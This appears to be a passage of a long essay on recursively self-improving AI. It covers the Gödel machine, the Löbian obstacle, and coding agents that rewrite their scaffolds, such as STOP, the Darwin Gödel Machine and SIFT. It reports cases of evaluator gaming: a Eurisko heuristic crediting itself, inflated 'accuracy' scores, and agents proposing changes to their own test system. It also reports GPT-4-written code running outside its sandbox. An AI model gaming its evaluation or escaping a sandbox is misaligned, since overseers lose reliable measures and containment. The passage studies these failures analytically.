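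Some recurrent networks are designed to change their own programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving programs since the 1980s, argues that a network's weights are its program. His 2020 paper, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, describes recurrent networks from 1992 onwards that can read and change their own weights while they run. The number of special outputs they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections, so 24 yes-or-no outputs would be enough to pick out any one of 10 million connections. Ordinary training sets the initial weights, and the network can then in principle run any procedure for changing them. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter used a less direct method, training LSTMs to learn new quadratic functions of two variables from examples, with the learning procedure running in the network's state. Karpathy's network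 had no outputs for changing its weights, and nobody had trained it to learn as Hochreiter's LSTMs did.

Changes to the training code can have the widest effects, but they are slow to test. If training takes three days, trying ten variants one after another takes a month. Researchers can save time by testing on smaller networks, although an improvement there might not carry over to larger ones. Some of the training code can be tested without training a model. For example, a faster routine for multiplying matrices only has to give the same results as the old one.

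The 2015 network had hardly any scaffold, but a modern coding agent has a lot. Changes to the scaffold take effect on the next task, though small improvements are hard to detect. If an agent solves 50% of its tasks and a new version solves 52%, one would need about 5,000 tasks per version to distinguish the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence, or somewhat fewer if both versions get the same tasks.

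### Outputs, tools and the system itself

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, use four criteria to separate agents that improve themselves from agents that merely solve tasks:

1. The change affects a part of the agent. Zhou and colleagues list memory, skills, tools, context, the organisation of the scaffold, and the weights.
2. The system generates the change from its own experience with code, such as test results.
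3. The agent keeps the change and uses it in later work.
4. The later work gets better, as a comparison with the agent before the change shows.

AlphaEvolve fails the first criterion because its search changes the programs written for the task, not the agent itself. A model that revises its draft after a failed test fails for the same reason.

An agent that repairs the shop's coupon function has improved an output. If it also writes a script that tests prices just below, at and just above any threshold, and gives that script to the shop, the script is another output. If it instead keeps the script and runs it on later jobs, it has improved its tools, which Zhou and colleagues count as part of the agent. The agent could also change its control loop so that it always checks thresholds before submitting, or its weights so that it makes fewer threshold mistakes. These changes affect more of the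 agent's decisions, but they are harder to undo and their effects are harder to trace.

The survey does not list training code separately. When AlphaEvolve speeds up code that trains Gemini, it does not change until Google gives it a model trained with that code.

The survey's criteria also do little to specify what carries out the change. Abolafia and colleagues' LSTM for BF learned from programs it had written, so its own output changed its weights, but the program that trained it stayed fixed. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives a stricter definition. He defines a learner's policy as everything the learner can modify, and calls the policy self-modifying only if it includes parts of the learning algorithm. The LSTM for BF does not meet this definition because it could not alter its training method.

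A program can modify itself without improving. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection without changing what they do. He distinguishes this from ordinary self-improvement, in which software tunes itself within a mostly fixed method, and from recursive self-improvement, of which he knew no working examples in 2015. He also asks what "self" means if most of the source code changes from one version to the next, and suggests that such a system is really trying to build a different system that achieves the same goals better.

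### Evolving the methods of evolution

In genetic programming, people normally design the mutation and crossover operators. Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis proposed evolving them as well. The operators are then programs too, and a second level of genetic programming searches for operators that produce better children. A third level can search for better ways of varying those operators, and so on. Schmidhuber (2017) describes his own thesis as the first concrete design for a recursively self-improving AI.

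If every operator gets a proper test, each level takes far more computing time than the one below it. A failed PushGP run on a beginner's exercise executes programs 60 million times, which takes 100 minutes at a tenth of a millisecond each. Finding out whether a new mutation operator raises the success rate from 20% to 25% would take roughly 550 runs with it, or more than five weeks on one processor. A search that tested 1,000 operators would take about a century, and that whole search would be a single test for the third level.

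The thesis also contains a different approach, a small language that can refer to and extend itself. According to the thesis's abstract, which Langdon's bibliography reproduces, the few empirical results include no concrete cases of self-reference. Computers of that era were clearly too weak to make such cases likely in a reasonable time.

Lee Spector's autoconstructive evolution, introduced in 2001, avoids separate tests of the operators. Every program in the population contains the code that makes its own children. A program that solves the task well but makes useless children leaves no lasting line of descendants, so selection acts on its reproduction code too. Programs that copy themselves would preserve their score but stop the search, so Spector's systems reject exact copies. In a 2017 bachelor's thesis, *Self-Programming Mutation and Crossover in Genetic Programming for Code Generation*,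 Pfanschilling also made the operators part of the evolving programs and found that this required several additional measures.

However, selection favors better reproduction code only indirectly, because a program survives on its own score and the benefits of better reproduction code appear only generations later. The programs also cannot change the language they are written in, the fitness function or the selection rule.

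### Eurisko

Schmidhuber's thesis drew partly on Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980. Lenat's earlier program AM had searched for interesting mathematical concepts using heuristics, rules of thumb such as looking at extreme cases. It eventually stopped finding interesting concepts, which Lenat blamed on its fixed set of heuristics. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so its heuristics could modify heuristics.

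Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981, at a tournament for a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles, while Lenat reviewed the results and steered the search. The resulting fleet won the tournament, and Eurisko won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit. Schmidhuber accordingly describes Eurisko as human-assisted and not autonomous.

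Eurisko also produced an early case of a program gaming its evaluator. One new heuristic got nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of anything valuable the system found. Lenat responded by protecting a small part of the code from modification.

Eurisko eventually stalled too. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had worked because its mathematical concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, where a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics needed longer programs, and small changes to those rarely produced anything useful. This is the same flat landscape Minsky described, but here the search is for better search methods. Lenat concluded that such systems needed much more knowledge and went on to build Cyc, a large collection of common-sense facts and rules.

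### The Gödel machine

Eurisko and the evolutionary systems tried out changes and kept those that seemed to help. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the available time. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life. The software can contain a description of itself without circularity, since a program can print its own text.

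The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of

$$u(\text{run the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the current program and go on searching})$$

Here $u$ is the expected utility. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the new code, which can overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. The new code can also change the utility function, but only if the change is useful under the old one.

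Schmidhuber proves that any such rewrite is globally optimal in a particular sense. The argument depends on the right-hand side of the inequality, which includes everything the machine would gain from rewrites it might find later. Suppose the machine earns 10 points an hour and has ten hours left. Rewrite A would raise this to 11 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. If the machine waits, it will find rewrite B after an hour and earn 20 points an hour from then on. Choosing A gives 10 × 11 = 110 points, and waiting gives 10 + 9 × 20 = 190. A greedy system would accept A, because it would earn only 100 points with no rewrite. The Gödel machine cannot prove that A is better than waiting, because waiting earns more. If A left the proof searcher intact and B still followed after an hour, the total would be 11 + 180 = 191, and the machine could use both.

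The optimality theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine has proved useful, so it would hold even for a machine that never proves anything. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### Whether useful proofs are within reach

Yampolskiy considers the approach optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. The search can take too long. In Schmidhuber's suggested method, the machine tries out programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time, which in one version halves with every extra bit of program length. A program of 100 bits, about 13 characters of ordinary text, would get one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the time. Even if it needed only a single step, the search would take more than 10³⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer that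 does 10¹⁸ steps per second. The method still counts as asymptotically optimal because this delay is a constant factor for any given program.

Schmidhuber replies that the machine need not start with such an ignorant search, because people can add useful theorems as axioms and the searcher can reuse methods that produced earlier proofs. Some proofs should be easy to find, such as a proof that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time it takes to make the change. He argues that where proofs are hard to find, humans face the same limits. The initial problem solver also keeps working during the search, so a fruitless search takes only its share of the time.

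These replies are more convincing for the running program than for the weights. It should be feasible to prove that a faster routine gives the same results as the old one. To prove that new weights will produce more useful C, the machine would need axioms about which programs people find useful, and nobody knows how to write those down. The method would therefore help least with the weights, which held nearly all of the 2015 network's skill.

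### Löb's theorem

Even with unlimited time, a system that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that also relies on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, which is called the Löbian obstacle, in a paper that Yudkowsky announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent very similar to a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action and takes a different one only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose it considers turning itself into a successor of the same design. To justify the change, it would argue that the successor will either take its default action or act on a proof, and that whatever the successor proves is true. This argument requires the agent's theory to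 infer that a statement is true from the fact that the successor can prove it.

If the agent and its successor use the same theory $T$, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and □φ means that $T$ proves φ. So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements it already proves. A theory that included this implication for every statement would prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and the claim that a disastrous rewrite is safe. Without the implication, the agent cannot justify even obviously harmless rewrites this way.

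The problem seems to be more than a quirk of formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a button at some point. It can press the button now or leave it for the next moment, when it will be in the same situation. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, and the agent never presses the button. An agent that trusts its later self completely can therefore make this error, which the Löbian obstacle prevents. A good solution must remove the obstacle without allowing the error.

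The obstacle should not block every rewrite. If a new version provably does exactly what the old one does but uses less electricity, the agent can compare the two without assuming that either reasons correctly.

### Replies to the obstacle

One reply is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. Fallenstein and Soares build a ladder of theories in which each can prove the one below it consistent. An agent that starts on the seventh step can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches the bottom. Starting on a higher step allows more rewrites, but the number is always finite.

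Fallenstein and Soares find another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only for a limited class of statements, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", where a computer can check what has happened up to any given time. An agent using these theories could go on rewriting itself forever. Fallenstein and Soares show that the class is large enough for the agent to compare total future rewards if the environment is computable and the agent values distant rewards less and less.

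Other replies change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes reasoning about what one is entitled to assert, and also mentions the simpler option of restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three standard assumptions about knowledge and belief and presents two logics that avoid it. Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, puts off pressing the button in almost the same way, so replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough by itself.

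Systems built since then use tests instead of proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one that evaluates rewrites on coding benchmarks, and *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes one that evaluates an agent by the benchmark scores of its descendants.

Tests also have theoretical limits. A gate is a program that reads a proposed update and always stops after accepting or rejecting it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Suppose the current program outputs 0 when it should output 1, and a proposed update contains a copy of the gate. The update runs the gate on itself and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a useless update that still outputs 0 or rejects an improvement that outputs 1.

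Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem. They extend the result to gates that use chance, and to searches that need to find only one improvement in a list of proposals. The Gödel machine lacks one side of the guarantee because it doesn't make improvements it can't prove.

The proof uses an update designed to defeat the gate, so it doesn't show how often a gate would fail on ordinary updates. The gate also regains its guarantees if it has a fixed number of proposals and a time limit for each test, but then they apply only to the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

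### What the early loops lacked

A LessWrong commenter has pointed out that a self-improvement loop was easy to write long before modern machine learning. A program can generate other programs, test them and change them at random. To apply such a program to itself, one scores each version by how quickly it finds better programs for a set of tasks that includes improving the program itself. The commenter thinks this would have been straightforward in the 1970s for anyone with a suitable machine, and that by the 1990s a bright student could have run it on a home computer.

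These loops had no good way to generate changes. Random edits rarely improve a program that searches for other programs, because many of its parts have to fit together, and Eurisko's heuristics had the same problem. The tests also took far too long, as the century of PushGP runs illustrates. Language models now propose much better changes, and computers are much faster.

Even with good changes and tests that take little compute, a system may stop improving itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. He suggests that the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and that the gains would stop after a few more passes. Each pass speeds up the compiler but adds no new optimisations, so it soon has none left to apply to itself.

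## Systems that rewrite their own code

Since 2022, researchers have been able to test premise 4 using language models in systems that edit part of their own code.

### A model that edits its own design

*Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models* (Sheng and Padmanabhan, 2022) describes a small transformer that reads and rewrites the code defining its own architecture. The code is a few lines of Python with four settings: the number of layers in each of the network's two halves, the number of attention heads, and the width of the layers that process each token separately.

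An ordinary program created the training data by writing random model definitions and changing one setting in each. The transformer learned to imitate these changes. The system then went through ten rounds of four steps:

1. It trains the current model on this data.
2. The model reads its own source code and writes eight variants.
3. The system discards variants that produce errors and trains each of the others briefly on 1,024 examples.
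4. The variant with the lowest average loss supplies the new source code, unless the original did better.

In one example, the model widened a layer from 1,024 to 1,331 units. Over several rounds, the rewritten models tended to reach lower losses.

This is close to what the LessWrong readers imagined in 2015, except that it used a transformer. A language model wrote variants of its own code, and selection chose among them. But the model had learned to make random changes, so its edits were probably no better than those of the program that generated its training data. Sheng and Padmanabhan do not compare the two. The improvement came from selection, and it was in predicting random edits, which is not a useful skill in itself.

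The published pseudocode would allow much larger changes. It takes the model, the training procedure and the data from the candidate's own code, then scores the candidate. A candidate that could change all three might lower its loss by switching to easier data. This problem did not arise because the trained model had learned to change only the four settings.

### STOP

A program that improves programs can also be given its own code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this with GPT-4. They wrote a short program, called the improver, that takes another program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Their procedure, slightly simplified, is:

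```
improver = seed_improver
repeat T times:
    improver = improver(score_improver, improver, language_model)
return improver

function score_improver(candidate):
    total = 0
    for each (score, program) in tasks:
        better_program = candidate(score, program, language_model)
        total = total + score(better_program)
    return total / number_of_tasks
```

In the third line, the improver receives itself as the program to improve. To score a new improver, the system runs it on some ordinary tasks and averages the scores of the programs it produces.

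In the main task, the program had to infer a hidden rule from labelled ten-bit strings, a few of them mislabelled, and predict the labels of new strings. The rule selects some of the bits and labels a string 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement in an experiment with five runs. It fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more.

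The seed improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), which more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5 was worse at editing the improver. It usually had reasonable ideas but wrote code that was wrong or too simple. One of its strategies was to replace random strings in a program, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver.

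GPT-4 often generated genetic algorithms, which skeptical_lurker had also suggested. Many of these mutated random characters or spliced pieces of text together, which had almost no chance of working. Others sensibly used the language model for mutation and crossover.

Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds of self-improvement, on five new tasks, and it beat the seed improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which concerns where to place facilities. Self-improvement had not used any of these tasks, so the improver's methods evidently work on more than the parity problem.

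Some versions exploited the scoring. One returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape and got an "accuracy" of over 1000%. This can happen if the software compares every prediction with every label. With 100 of each, about half of the 10,000 comparisons would match by chance, and 5,000 matches divided by 100 is 5000%. In a separate test, Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 improvements to the seed improver. A text search flagged 42 of them for apparently running code outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate. In the code comments, GPT-4 gave reasons such as efficiency.

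STOP changes only the scaffold, and Zelikman and colleagues do not call it full recursive self-improvement. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil later rounds.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids that problem by keeping an archive of earlier versions. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, it replaces the proofs required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests on coding benchmarks. It starts with one simple coding agent, a Python program around a language model. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration has five steps:

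1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent's benchmark logs go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, producing a child.
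4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two attempts another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the self-editing and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later one solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent solved 14.2% and the best later one solved 30.7%.

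Many of the successful changes were practical. The first agent could replace only whole files, so it had to copy all the text it was not changing. A descendant added a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text, much as DeepFix's network wrote only the line to be changed. Other changes made the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best solution.

Two comparison runs tested the design. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so improved agents never edited anything. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other run kept no archive and always edited the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full system scored higher than both runs on both benchmarks. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

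A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put the cost of such searches at more than $22,000. The best agent did about as well as the leading open-source agent the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best closed systems.

Premise 4 therefore holds for the scaffold. A coding agent can edit its own program and become much better at other programming tasks. But the language model's weights, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future system rewrite its training code, but they did not try this because training a large language model takes so much computation.

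In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a line of agents raised its score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. As with GenProg and the trained models that cheat on tests, the search favored whatever scored well, even when it wasn't what the designers intended.

### How selection exaggerates progress

Even an honest benchmark can report improvement where there is none. Suppose that a system produces 50 equally good agents, each with a 50% chance of solving any task, and tests each one on 100 tasks. The scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean:

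$$0.50 + 2.25\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}} \approx 0.61$$

The best agent will look about 11 points better than it is. If it then attempts 100 new tasks, its expected score is 50%.

Doubling the number of agents would raise this error only to about 12.5 points, while using 400 tasks per agent would halve it. The error is also smaller if some tasks are so easy or so hard that luck doesn't affect the results.

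Selection can find real improvements despite the noise. If the agents' true success rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer will score about 16 points above average, but its true success rate will be only about 8 points above average.

The Polyglot results of the Darwin Gödel Machine probably contain an error of this kind. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, the first agent scored 14.2% and the selected agent scored 30.7%, so most of the gain remained. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is also much too large to be luck, because chance would move a score on 200 tasks by only about 3.5 points.

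Gideoni and colleagues found clearer evidence of the problem when they tested scaffolds written by a language model for AIME, a mathematics competition. The scaffolds control how GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answers the questions. The researchers compared two code evolution systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, with independent sampling of scaffolds. They used the 2024 questions to select each method's best scaffold, then tested it on the 2025 questions.

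All three chosen scaffolds lost more than ten percentage points. A hand-written scaffold, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, lost only about five points and did best on the test. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but that should have affected all the scaffolds. When the researchers ran the automatically designed scaffolds ten more times, their scores on the 2024 questions fell too, so luck had influenced the selection.

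These scaffolds did not edit themselves, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors also select agents by noisy scores. More testing would help, but reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point on the 2025 questions would take more than 60 attempts per question, at over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a quick test for every scaffold and a longer one for the promising ones. With this method, independent sampling found a scaffold only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

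### Learning more from each failure

The systems that followed the Darwin Gödel Machine are designed to get more information from their test runs or to use fewer of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) pools an agent's results with those of its descendants when deciding which agent to edit next. Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks and its children 12 of 30, while agent B has solved 5 of 10 and its children 20 of 30. A's own score is higher, but HGM is more likely to edit B because B and its children have solved 25 of 40 tasks, compared with 18 of 40 for A and its children.

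*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) builds on HGM but changes the evidence an agent gets when it edits itself. In the earlier systems, an agent usually works from its record of one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also give the agent records of attempts at several tasks, or of another lineage's attempt at the same task. The archive already contains these records, so using them requires no additional test runs.

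A single failure can have many possible causes. If an agent searched a project, edited a file, ran tests and read long output before failing, any of these four steps might be at fault, and picking one at random would find the right one a quarter of the time. If the agent also failed a second task in which it only looked up documentation and read long output, and both failures had the same cause, the likely cause is reading long output, because it is the only step the tasks share. An agent with both records could therefore identify that step without guessing at random.

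Comparing lineages is a kind of crossover. The agent looks at how a related agent approached the task and adapts that approach to its own program instead of copying the code.

The proof that these comparisons speed up improvement assumes that they provide sound evidence about the cause of a failure. Liu and colleagues chose the size of this advantage in their simulation, so the simulation shows how much faster the search would be with better diagnoses. It doesn't test whether a language model makes better diagnoses from the extra records.

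In experiments with real agents, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small language model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. This gain is much larger than that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the two systems used different language models, so we can't tell from the scores how much the new kinds of evidence contributed. Fu and colleagues note that HGM draws its search tasks from the full benchmark. If the Mendel Gödel Machine does this too, its final score includes tasks that guided the search.

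### A judge in place of some tests

Fu and colleagues address the cost of testing. In their system, SIFT, a language model acts as a judge. It reads the code of two agents and says which it expects to be better. Each new agent meets up to ten strong earlier ones, and SIFT combines the results using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every agent a strength θ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

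An agent with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The system ranks the agents by strength and chooses which to edit next using only their ranks, not the strength values, along with their benchmark scores and the number of times it has already edited each one. It can create new versions of a promising agent before that agent's own tests are finished.

Ten comparisons cost 44 cents, whereas testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. With o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full benchmark, and three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7%, but it used a different model for the editing. SIFT is better compared with its own run without a judge, which reached 29.8%. The paper gives the cost of the o3-mini search as about $87 for 20 steps and $150 for 30.

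A second experiment, on Terminal-Bench, shows what can happen when a system selects by score alone. Fu and colleagues chose agents after a search that used 50 tasks, then tested each chosen agent three times on all 89.

| Agent | Score in the search | Average score on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 28% | 29.2% |
| Judge's first choice | 36% | 36.7% |
| Highest scorer in the same search | 38% | 28.1% |
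| Highest scorer in a search without a judge | 38% | 29.2% |

Neither of the highest scorers was better than the starting agent on the full benchmark. Luck alone could have produced their scores. If 20 agents each had a 29% chance of solving any task, the best of them would on average score about 41% on 50 tasks.

The code of the highest-scoring agent in the judged search supports this explanation. Its main addition was a routine for checking its own work, but the routine was switched off by default. The judge found this in the code and ranked another agent higher. The judge's first choice ran commands more reliably, with time limits and shorter output. Each kind of search was run only once, so this is not yet strong evidence that choosing by judge generally works better than choosing by score.

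The judge in this experiment was a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, so the agents were not improving entirely by their own judgement. A weaker judge ranked the agents fairly well overall but was less reliable among the best agents. Reading code can't completely replace running tests, and SIFT still uses tests to check its candidates.

In some Polyglot runs, the model that diagnosed failures proposed changes to the test system, such as longer time limits or more retries. Fu and colleagues blocked these by restricting which files the agents could edit.

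### Improvement without benchmark runs

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, remove benchmark tasks from the search. Their system, ELITE, reads the current agent's code, proposes seven improvements and writes each into a separate copy of the agent. It checks that the copies run properly, compares their code and writes a new agent that combines the compatible improvements.

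In one case, one copy of the agent could read a command's complete output, and another reported the exit code, which shows whether a command succeeded. ELITE put both features into the next agent. A new agent replaces the current one only if it passes further checks, including brief tests of its main functions. The system therefore still runs programs and uses the results, but it never measures whether a new version solves more benchmark tasks.

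Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with new runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM. All three started with the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to make edits and to solve tasks. The two older systems guided their searches with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which the researchers also used to measure the results. None of the searches used the other two benchmarks. The scores are averages over three runs of each system.

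| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours of search | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE scored nearly as well as the other systems on the tasks they had used in their searches, and better on the other benchmarks. Without the checks, the average Pro score fell to 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's. In one run, one of the first seven copies solved only 3.3% of the tasks, while the other six solved between 76.7% and 83.3%.

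In another variant, Ren and colleagues tested all seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the one with the highest score. This raised the final Pro score to 91.7% but lowered the other two scores to 70.0% and 62.0%. The result fits the idea that selection favors changes that suit the benchmark, but it comes from a single run.

ELITE also improved a better agent, the established open-source mini-swe-agent, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The Pro score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% (seven more tasks out of 60), the Verified score from 70% to 78% and the Polyglot score from 72% to 78%. Self-editing can apparently still help a strong model, although there is some doubt about how much because this was a single run.

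### Making more of the system editable

Other systems let agents change parts that stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to make changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how Live-SWE-agent adds tools to its scaffold while working on a task. A new tool can help with that task, but the agent has less evidence about whether it will help with others.

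The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes part of its evaluator. Fu and colleagues describe a reviewing agent that gives early feedback on Polyglot tasks and evolves together with the coding agent. Such a reviewer might keep up with agents that outgrow a fixed test, but it could become too lenient, so some independent measure of progress has to stay outside the system's control.

### Whether the gains carry over

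An improvement to a scaffold is more useful if it also works with other language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks when Zhang and colleagues put it into the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. With o3-mini, the evolved agent solved 33.0% and the original 23.0%. Claude 3.7 had the same weights in both agents, so it must already have been able to write many of the necessary fixes, but the original scaffold prevented it from doing so.

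The same agents also improved scores on other benchmarks, but unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly matching the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The later runs by Ren and colleagues were less encouraging. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor HGM gained more than 1.3 points on the two benchmarks outside the search. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained six points on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot, while HGM gained six on SWE-bench Verified and eight on Polyglot. Newer models may depend less on the scaffold, which would leave fewer general faults to repair.

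Overfitting to SWE-bench Pro may also explain part of the difference between the benchmarks, but it can't explain all of it. ELITE had no access to the results on Pro, yet with DeepSeek it gained 25.6 points there and only 9.3 and 5.3 on the other two. The starting agent probably had faults that mattered more on the Pro tasks, and all three systems could have repaired those faults without learning anything about the tasks themselves.

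Improved scaffolds from the newer systems also work with other models. Fu and colleagues report higher Polyglot scores when they put two other OpenAI models into SIFT's best agents. The scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved for Qwen scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both the model and the scaffold affect that score, so measuring the scaffold's contribution requires a comparison with DeepSeek's score on the original scaffold.

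### Better at editing or only at the benchmark

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench measure how well an agent repairs other people's software. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher will also be better at editing itself, since both are programming tasks. The best evidence for this is a comparison run in which the original agent made all the edits. It levelled off sooner than the run in which improved agents did the editing. If the improved agents had been no better at editing, the two runs should have differed little. The improved tool for replacing text is a plausible reason for the difference, because it would help an agent change its own files as well as other people's.

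Other skills may not carry over to self-editing. Making several attempts and choosing the best can raise a benchmark score, but it helps with self-editing only if the agent can recognise a good change to itself. In STOP, for example, GPT-3.5's random replacements did little harm in task solutions but ruined the improver. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that an improver that does better on other programs may not be better at improving itself. HGM uses descendants' scores, which makes sense only if an agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be.

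Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an updated agent with a frozen earlier version on held-out tasks, under the same conditions. For self-editing, one could have the first and last agents of a run each write 50 modifications to the same third agent, then test the results on new tasks. A consistent difference would show which was the better editor. Rising benchmark scores cannot show this, because later agents also have better parents to start from.

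In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examine in detail, five of the ten generations failed to produce an acceptable new version, two in the first half and three in the second. The five accepted changes together raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 86.7%, although two of them lowered it. The system showed no sign of becoming more reliable at changing itself during this run, but ten generations are too few to rule that out.

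## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

The fifth premise of the 2015 argument is that an improved system is also a better improver. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds offer only slight evidence for the premise.

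### A model of compounding

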